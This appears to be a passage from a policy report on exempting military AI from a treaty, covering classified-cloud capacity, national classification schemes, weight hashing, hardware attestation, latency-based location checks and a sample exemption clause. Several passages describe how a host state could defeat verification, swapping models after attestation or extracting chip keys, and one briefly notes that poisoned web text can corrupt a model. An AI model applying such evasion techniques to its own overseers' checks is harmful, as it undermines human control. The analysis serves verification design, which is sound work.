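| Trainium2 chips | About 1.6 million | About 1.4 million |
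| Nvidia GB200 chips | About 620,000 | About 520,000 |

The choice of chip affects the number of chips more than the meaning of "capacity" does. The Nvidia chips are faster, though, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in chip numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400-megawatt data center fits just under 30,000 servers with Nvidia's older H200 chips. At eight chips per server, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 780,000 chips, which is within the table's range.

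The price makes the first column look more likely. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $49 billion for 1.3 gigawatts. That is close to Amazon's figure, although Amazon said "up to" $50 billion and building costs vary.

Even a small share of this capacity would be a lot to exempt. Suppose a tenth of it, 130 megawatts, went to the Secret and Top Secret regions. By Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle, 130 megawatts of Trainium2 chips would match about 98,000 H100s. Working together at 40% of their top speed, they could reach the training limit Scher and colleagues propose, 10^24 FLOP, in about seven hours.

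#### What accreditation costs

A defender of the boundary can reply that accrediting capacity takes time and money and leaves records. At New Carlisle, land clearing began in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, at an estimated cost of $15 billion. A Secret cloud also needs a cleared building, cleared staff and a government contract.

A construction time of sixteen months and a cost of $15 billion will not stop a rich government that wants secret computing power. A government could also save time by accrediting an existing building, as long as it dedicated the hardware to classified work. But it would lose the building's civilian customers, such as insurance firms, because they can't use a cloud on a closed government network. That loss is a better safeguard than the cost of construction because it makes exempting a whole commercial AI industry very unattractive,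 though it doesn't stop a state from exempting its own projects.

The government that granted the accreditation holds the records, and some are classified. Its legislature or auditor might be able to read them, but a foreign government could not unless the treaty required it. Regular reports of exempt computing capacity, like those that paragraph 14 requires for nuclear material, would give foreign governments much of the information they lack. Amazon has already published the total capacity of its planned expansion, and only the breakdown by accreditation level is missing.

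### Equivalents in other countries

Impact Levels are a US Defense Department system, so every other party would need its own way to identify exempt environments. Several governments have closed clouds or are building them, but their approval processes differ.

The United Kingdom publishes its three classification tiers (OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET), but in 2023 its Ministry of Defence began to replace accreditation with a policy called Secure by Design, under which the people in charge of a system manage its security risks throughout its life. A treaty that exempted only "accredited" environments might therefore fail to exempt new British military systems. "Formally authorized to handle" would be safer wording, and Britain would have to specify which decision counted as authorization.

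Australia announced in July 2024 that AWS would build it a Top Secret cloud, at a cost of at least A$2 billion, and planned to have it running by 2027. The government has not disclosed the locations of the cloud's three data centers. The cloud is for defense and the national intelligence community, which includes Australia's financial intelligence agency, so it is not purely military. The published security manual of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, requires the agency's own head or a delegate to authorize each Top Secret system.

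In 2025 BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, chose an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for a planned closed cloud that only the forces will use. An air gap does not by itself mean that a cloud is approved to hold information marked GEHEIM, the German equivalent of Secret. German law treats even its lowest marking, for documents restricted to official use, as classified, whereas the United States would usually call similar information controlled but unclassified. If a treaty exempted all "classified" systems, Germany would therefore get a wider exemption than the United States.

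NATO chose the same Google product in 2025 for a training and analysis center in Poland. The alliance has its own classification levels and accreditation authorities. Since NATO is not a state, an exemption only for environments "a state party has accredited" would not cover its networks unless a member also accredited them. The drafters could fix this by letting parties name international organizations whose accreditations count.

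China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, requires computer systems that hold secrets to have protection matched to their classification level and to pass an inspection before use. The law is public, but many of the technical standards are not, and the Central Military Commission makes separate rules for the armed forces. State secrets can include economic, social and scientific matters, so a system can qualify without any military role. China also has a better-known, five-level scheme for protecting ordinary networks. English translations sometimes call both schemes "classified protection", so a careless translation could exempt the networks of banks and hospitals.

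| Party | Level a treaty could cite | Who uses the systems | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | SECRET and above | Military and civilian government | Classification policy |
| Australia | SECRET and above | Military and civilian government; the new Top Secret cloud is for defense and intelligence | Classification policy and security manual |
| Germany | GEHEIM and above | Military and civilian government; the BWI cloud is for the armed forces | Classification rules |
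| NATO | NATO SECRET and above | Military and civilian staff of NATO and its members | Names of the levels and some policies |
| China | *Jimi*, the middle of three levels, and above | Communist Party, government and military, with separate military rules | The law, but not the main technical standards |

The Chinese entry shows why a treaty should not match classification levels by name. Translators often render China's lowest level, *mimi*, as "secret", but the American test for Secret is that disclosure would cause serious harm, which is the test Chinese law sets for its middle level.

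Allied governments already list equivalent classification markings in their agreements on sharing secrets, and an AI treaty could include a similar list in an annex. If the main text also listed the essential properties of an exempt environment, a state that changed its national rules could keep the exemption only for environments that still had those properties.

### What an outsider could verify

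Suppose a government declares that it runs a tested commercial model in a Secret data center at a certain address. Another government might want to check that the site exists, that the model runs there, and that its weights match the ones evaluators tested.

#### The site

Epoch AI finds large data centers using news reports, satellite images and building permits. Its researchers search the images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found them by looking for buildings that resembled Amazon's data centers in Indiana. They can often use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how many megawatts a site's computing equipment can draw, and they think such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

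Satellite monitoring has gaps that matter for classified clouds. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Sites below 100 megawatts often escape notice, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, so satellite images would rarely show whether a data center is Secret or commercial.

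Inspectors who got inside under managed access could learn more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an audit of whether a data center is as secure as its owner claims. It may be easy to confirm that the chips are protected from theft, but harder to confirm the much higher security needed to protect model weights. For the exemption, inspectors would mainly need to confirm that the hardware is separate and the network is closed, though a single hidden cable could defeat the network check.

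The paper also suggests comparing a site's expected electricity use with its actual use. By the estimate above, 10,000 GB200 chips at full load need about 21 megawatts for computing equipment. A reading of 30 megawatts would suggest undeclared machines, but a reading of 21 would not rule them out, because the operator could run hidden chips while leaving some declared ones idle.

#### The weights

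A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Evaluators could use it like this:

1. They test a model and calculate the hash of the exact weights they tested.
2. They sign the hash and put it on a list of tested models.
3. Someone in the classified cloud calculates the hash of the weights there.
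4. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, since nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

No one has to move the weights or show them to an inspector. But any change to the file gives a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

The hashes will therefore no longer match after any fine-tuning, even if it changes only one of a trillion weights. They will also differ if an engineer compresses the model to fit on fewer chips or saves it in another format. An inspector can tell from the new hash that the file is different, but not whether the military has taught the model to read maps, removed its refusals or replaced it with another model.

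A model can behave differently from the approved version even if its weights file has the approved hash. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. A treaty would therefore need hashes of everything the instance loads, including adapters.

Publishing the hash would also reveal which model the military uses, since anyone with a copy of the model file could calculate the same hash. A device inside the cloud could avoid this by comparing the hash with the list of tested models and reporting only "match" or "no match".

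For fine-tuned models, the parties could keep a chain of records. Baker and colleagues describe certificates, signed by the chips, which confirm that a model came from particular code and data. Such a certificate could link a fine-tuned model's hash to the tested original and to the hash of the training data, without disclosing the data. Evaluators would still have to test the fine-tuned model to know what it could do.

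#### The running instance

Staff could calculate the right hash from an approved file and then run a different one. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this by having the computer report on its own software:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip or a security module attached to it, and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check signatures.
2. As the computer starts, it hashes each program before running it and stores the results in protected memory.
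3. The program that runs the model hashes the weights as it loads them and adds that result.
4. The inspector sends a random number, so that the computer can't reuse an old answer.
5. The hardware signs the number together with the stored hashes, and the inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

Some of this technology is already in use. AWS states that its model service in GovCloud can verify the integrity of its computers by attestation, and that no operator can see the weights while a model runs. AWS runs the service and gives these assurances to its customers, but they don't prove to a foreign government which weights are loaded. Baker and colleagues note that developers have released a limited version of signed model certificates as open-source software, but warn that deliberately disguised weights may be difficult to identify.

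A foreign government would have to trust the chip's maker, which may be a company in the state under inspection. The host would also have the hardware in its own building for years, and its skilled engineers could try to extract the secret key, which would let them sign any report they liked.

An air gap slows the exchange but does not prevent it. A courier could carry the random number in on a disk and bring the signed answer out after security officers had checked it for secrets. The answer would describe the instance only at one moment, and staff could load another model an hour later. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would make such a swap riskier, but a military might see them as interference with its operations.

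#### The location

Attestation can identify a chip without showing where it is. One way to check is to measure how long the chip takes to answer:

1. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The computer multiplies half the total time by the speed of light, which gives the greatest possible distance.

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. The operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light.

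The result is usually a large circle on a map, because cables take detours, signals travel about a third more slowly in glass fiber than in a vacuum, and the chip needs time to sign. A check like this might show that a chip was in the declared part of a country, but not which room it was in. The exempt room can be down the hall from civilian servers, so the check is much too coarse to show which side of the boundary a chip is on.

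A trusted computer on the internet can't check the location of a chip on an air-gapped network, because it can't reach the chip. Inspectors would have to bring a trusted computer to the site and connect it under the host's supervision, and by then they could read the chip's serial number instead. Location checks are more useful for chips outside classified clouds, for example to show that hardware declared civilian is still in its declared region. Even there, the chip that responds could be passing the real work to another machine.

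None of these checks would find an instance running on chips that a government had never declared. For that problem, Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof chips that block prohibited work wherever they are. Militaries would be reluctant to buy such chips, because a faulty or maliciously designed blocking mechanism could stop their AI during a war.

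## Combining the environment with other tests

Besides accreditation, drafters could consider who ordered an instance, what people use it for, or which earlier models its weights came from when deciding whether it is military.

| Test | An instance is exempt if | Evidence that would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | it runs in an environment that a state party has accredited at or above level L | The accreditation decision, and an inspection of the hardware and network |
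| Customer | a military or intelligence body of a state party ordered it | The contract and any subcontracts |
| Purpose | people use it only for military, defense or national security work | Logs of what users asked, and records of what they did with the answers |
| Lineage | its weights descend from a model that a developer trained for military use | Training records going back to the first model in the line |

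### Customer, purpose and lineage

The customer test would exempt both GenAI.mil and a cheap attack drone, while a boundary at Secret would keep both under the treaty. It would also exempt a great deal of routine administrative work. A person familiar with how OpenAI's customers use its models told Fortune that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine work in personnel, logistics and contracting. The contract may not limit the customer to military work either. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports summarized by Fudan University.

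Drafters would also have to decide which bodies count as military customers. The White House memorandum of June 2026 applies to a "national security enterprise" that includes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or otherwise serves "a national security role". Its addressees include the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Energy. A treaty that borrowed this definition could exempt much of the US government, so naming each body in an annex would be safer. The annex could name only part of a ministry, much as OpenAI's agreement covers the Defense Department but not its intelligence agencies.

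A signed contract would settle most disputes, but other governments rarely see one. OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, but disputed contract language was still coming to light that September (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). Contracts can also run through intermediaries. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon, so an inspector who read only Anthropic's contracts might not find the military customer.

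The purpose test, which the EU AI Act uses, comes closest to what people mean by "military", but purpose is the hardest criterion to prove. Under EU case law, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. Verfassungsblog points out that nobody can apply this distinction when a product goes on the market, because it depends on later events. Once the product is in use, the best evidence is the users' logs, which a military would most want to withhold. Purpose is easier to judge for physical equipment, since a guidance computer installed in a missile has no plausible civilian use.

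Under the lineage test, a model descends from another if its developer started from the other model's weights, for example by fine-tuning or compressing them. Signed training records could prove this. Without records, an expert with both models' weights could compare them, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. Distillation, training a new model on an older one's answers, is harder to detect because the new model can acquire many of the older one's abilities without sharing any weights.

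A test based on a model's lineage misclassifies most of today's military AI. The GPT-5.2 instance that planners use in a Secret cloud is derived from a commercial model, so it would not be exempt. A model trained for an army would stay exempt even after its developer sold it to insurers. The test works only if military and commercial models have separate lineages.

### The argument for separate military models

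Some researchers think militaries may need such a separation for their own security. *Mind the Gap* is by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group often critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. *Mind the Gap* concludes that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models, and gives three main reasons:

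- Commercial developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where an enemy can plant material that corrupts a model. The people who label data or rate a model's answers could also corrupt it.
- Military engineers normally document every component of a critical system so that they can show nobody has tampered with it. They can't do this for a commercial model because its data and labor come from too many unknown sources.
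- An enemy can use the commercial model to practice attacks on a military version built from it. Commercial models also absorb personal data, which an enemy could extract and use to find targets.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker accept that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could see its answers might still extract data from it. They recommend that governments assess whether such models are feasible and more accurate. In its summary of *Mind the Gap*, the institute is less cautious and concludes that separate military systems "will be necessary".

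The institute's later paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the argument to testing and compares military AI to aircraft, which regulators approve for a particular design and use. It argues that general tests can't show whether a model is fit for a specific mission, and that training for general tasks adds ways for it to fail. When the Defense Department hired its first four leading AI developers, Khlaaf said in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute that proper testing usually takes much longer than those contracts allowed. Khlaaf later argued, in a comment about the Anthropic and OpenAI negotiations, that the companies' "red lines" distract from the technology's inaccuracy.

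The concern about tampering is the most persuasive part of the case, because a government can't inspect data that it never received. But new weights alone wouldn't remove the problem, because an army has far too little text of its own to train a leading language model. It would probably use web data too, and would have to vet it. Separation may also protect less than it seems to against attacks practiced on other models, since *Mind the Gap* itself reports that attackers can always construct attacks that work across existing models.

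Separating military models from civilian ones would make the lineage test workable, and exempting a military model would no longer risk exempting a civilian product as well. But foreign evaluators would lose their easiest way to learn what military models can do, which is to test the commercial copy.

### Why governments keep buying commercial models

US policy takes the opposite approach. The June memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to use custom or in-house models when security or the mission rules out a commercial one. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and the Defense Department aims to provide them within 30 days of public release.

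Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. In remarks reported by Vincent, he said the department wants several suppliers because the leading developer changes every month, perhaps every week. A single government-built model would again leave the department dependent on one line of development, with no other model to switch to if it fell behind.

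The other objection is cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of the 2026 spending presumably went to serving customers. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 spending to training and related research.

The final training run is a small part of such budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million for the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research. A military laboratory that wanted to lead the field would have to pay for its own experiments, but one that was willing to follow could copy what worked for a fraction of the cost. The US Defense Department could afford either, though $5 billion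 a year is more than many countries spend on their armed forces.

Some companies are already building military AI on a smaller scale. Smack Technologies, a startup co-founded by a former Marine, raised $32 million to train models on military intelligence and operators' experience, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). That is less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Sherman Williams, who invests in such startups, conceded to Defense One that none will beat the big developers on reasoning tests, but argued that a model 85% as capable is still better if it works where troops have no connection to a data center.

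Williams also said these startups are mostly adapting open-source models for classified use, so many of their products would not be separate in the sense used in *Mind the Gap*. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) suggests open-weight models designed for defense as one way for the government to regain control. That would free the military from a supplier's terms, but an enemy could download the same weights.

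Militaries will therefore probably keep using commercial weights for most office and intelligence work, and use specialized models mainly on equipment in the field. A treaty's exemption has to handle both kinds of model.

### Four ways to combine the tests

#### Accreditation plus a second condition

The first option would exempt an instance only if it ran in an accredited environment and also passed the customer or purpose test. In the earlier invented example, 250 military and 100 civilian instances ran at level 6 or above. If the treaty also required a military customer, only the 250 military instances would be exempt. Purity would rise from 71% to 100%, but coverage would stay at 25%, because adding a condition cannot exempt more military instances.

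The customer's identity works better as a second condition than the purpose of the use, because officials can show who has accounts on an instance without revealing what those users ask. This condition would require planners and diplomats to use separate instances. Starting a second instance is easy, but it ties up expensive chips, and each instance may sit idle for part of the day.

OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department is the closest real example of combined tests. It limits the customer by excluding intelligence agencies, the purpose by applying the company's red lines, and the environment by keeping the models in a cloud. The agreement restricts what a military may do rather than defining an exemption, but it shows that a developer and a defense ministry can agree to several tests at once.

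#### A presumption that others can rebut

A treaty could presume that an accredited environment is military until another party produces evidence that it isn't. For example, a state might find a public tender showing that a housing agency processes benefit claims in an exempt cloud, and take it to a review panel. The accrediting government would then have to explain. It might show that the agency's instance runs on separate hardware, or concede the point and lose the exemption for that cloud.

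The panel would need a minimum standard of evidence, or a rival could challenge every secret site just to see how its owner responded. A harder problem is that evidence is easier to get in some countries than in others. Much of what outsiders know about Claude on classified networks comes from American court records and journalists. A government with secret courts and a controlled press would face fewer challenges, even if it broke the rules more often.

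#### A declared list with a ceiling

Under this option, each state lists its exempt environments and the computing capacity of each, and the total may not exceed an agreed ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is equivalent to 20,000 H100s, and a state has listed clouds equivalent to 19,000. If it accredits another cloud equivalent to 4,000, it must keep at least 3,000 of the combined 23,000 under the treaty.

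The ceiling makes exempt capacity scarce, so a defense ministry has its own reason not to process benefit claims in a Secret cloud. Agreeing on a number would be hard. A ceiling high enough for a large army would still allow a large training run, because 20,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. Demand is also growing, since the June memorandum orders a plan for new high-security AI computing facilities. A government that keeps its sites secret, as Australia does, would also want to declare their locations only in confidence.

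#### Losing the exemption on the way out

The last option ends the exemption when weights, or models derived from them, leave the accredited environment. The basic rule already does this for the copy that leaves, because an instance is exempt only while it runs inside. But it does not require disclosure of the model's history. Evaluators should learn how the developer trained the weights and what went wrong while the model was in secret use.

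"Derived" should include distilled models as well as fine-tuned and compressed ones. "Leave" is a poor trigger because the developer keeps the original file and can later sell the model to businesses without moving anything out of the classified cloud. The treaty should instead apply the duty when the model first enters service outside the classified cloud.

### A sample clause

The following clause combines all four options. It is an illustration, not taken from any treaty or proposal:

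> 1. An instance of an AI model is exempt from duties on its operation while (a) it runs in an environment that a party has formally authorized for information at or above level L and has declared under paragraph 2, and (b) only bodies named in Annex A use it.
> 2. Each party shall declare its exempt environments and their computing capacity. The total shall not exceed the ceiling in Annex B.
> 3. If another party presents credible evidence that an environment or its instances do not meet paragraph 1, the exemption there ends after 90 days unless the declaring party satisfies the review panel that they do.
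> 4. Duties on training and weights apply in every environment. If a model has been in service only in exempt environments, the developer shall give evaluators the model's training record and a list of its serious faults before the model, or one derived from it, enters service elsewhere.

With L set at Secret, the clause and the three rival tests give these results:

| Case | Customer test | Purpose test | Lineage test | Sample clause |
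|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's assistant at level 6, using a commercial model | Exempt | Exempt | Under the treaty | Exempt |
| Army logistics chatbot at level 5, using a commercial model | Exempt | Probably exempt | Under the treaty | Under the treaty |
| Open-weight model adapted for a cheap attack drone | Exempt | Exempt | Under the treaty | Under the treaty |
| Business use of a model first trained for classified work | Under the treaty | Under the treaty | Exempt | Under the treaty, with its history disclosed |

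#### The analyst's assistant

For example, a military intelligence analyst might use GPT-5.2 in a Secret cloud to summarize reports. If Annex A names the analyst's agency and the government has declared the cloud, the clause lifts the duties on operating the instance. If diplomats also have accounts on the instance, the instance fails condition (b), and the agency must give them a separate instance or lose the exemption.

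The clause handles this case well, except that other governments can't see the list of accounts. They would have to rely on the agency to keep diplomats off it unless someone revealed a breach.

#### The logistics chatbot

Suppose an army uses a chatbot at level 5 to order fuel and spare parts. The chatbot falls under the treaty, so the army must report serious accidents and admit inspectors. The army could escape these duties by moving the chatbot to a Secret cloud, but this would use up some of the capacity that the ceiling allows.

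The clause does not stop inspectors from seeing unclassified logs, which could reveal troop movements. The parties could limit inspections of unclassified military instances to accident records and filter settings, with no access to users' questions.

#### The drone

An army adapts an open-weight model to recognize vehicles and loads it onto thousands of cheap drones. No official has authorized the drones to hold Secret information, so the clause does not exempt them. Even if an official had, the army would have to declare each drone as an environment and update the list whenever one crashed.

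This is the clause's worst failure, because the drone is more clearly military than anything in the Secret cloud. A fifth paragraph could exempt models running on equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Purpose is a workable test here because an inspector can usually recognize a weapon. The paragraph should lift only the duties on operation, so that it doesn't cancel any rules on autonomous weapons. Some disputes would remain, for example over a surveillance drone that police could also fly.

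#### The model sold later

Suppose, as before, that agencies use a new model for a year in a Top Secret cloud before its developer sells it to businesses. Evaluators should already have tested the model, since the duties on training and weights applied from the start. Paragraph 4 also gives evaluators its training record and a list of its faults before the first business can use it.

A fault that appeared in secret use may itself be classified. The agencies could describe the fault without revealing the mission, but they might also keep the fault from the developer, which then couldn't report it.

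A developer could also avoid paragraph 4 by training a new model from scratch, using what the developer had learned from the agencies' feedback. The new model would not be derived from the old one under any workable definition, because it would use none of the old model's weights or answers. Evaluators would test it like any other new model, without being told about the year of secret use.

#### Undeclared clouds

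The ceiling also gives a government that has used up its allowance a reason to open another Secret cloud without declaring it. The instances there are not exempt under the clause, but foreign inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. Raising the ceiling weakens this incentive but lets the government declare nearly everything and keep it exempt.
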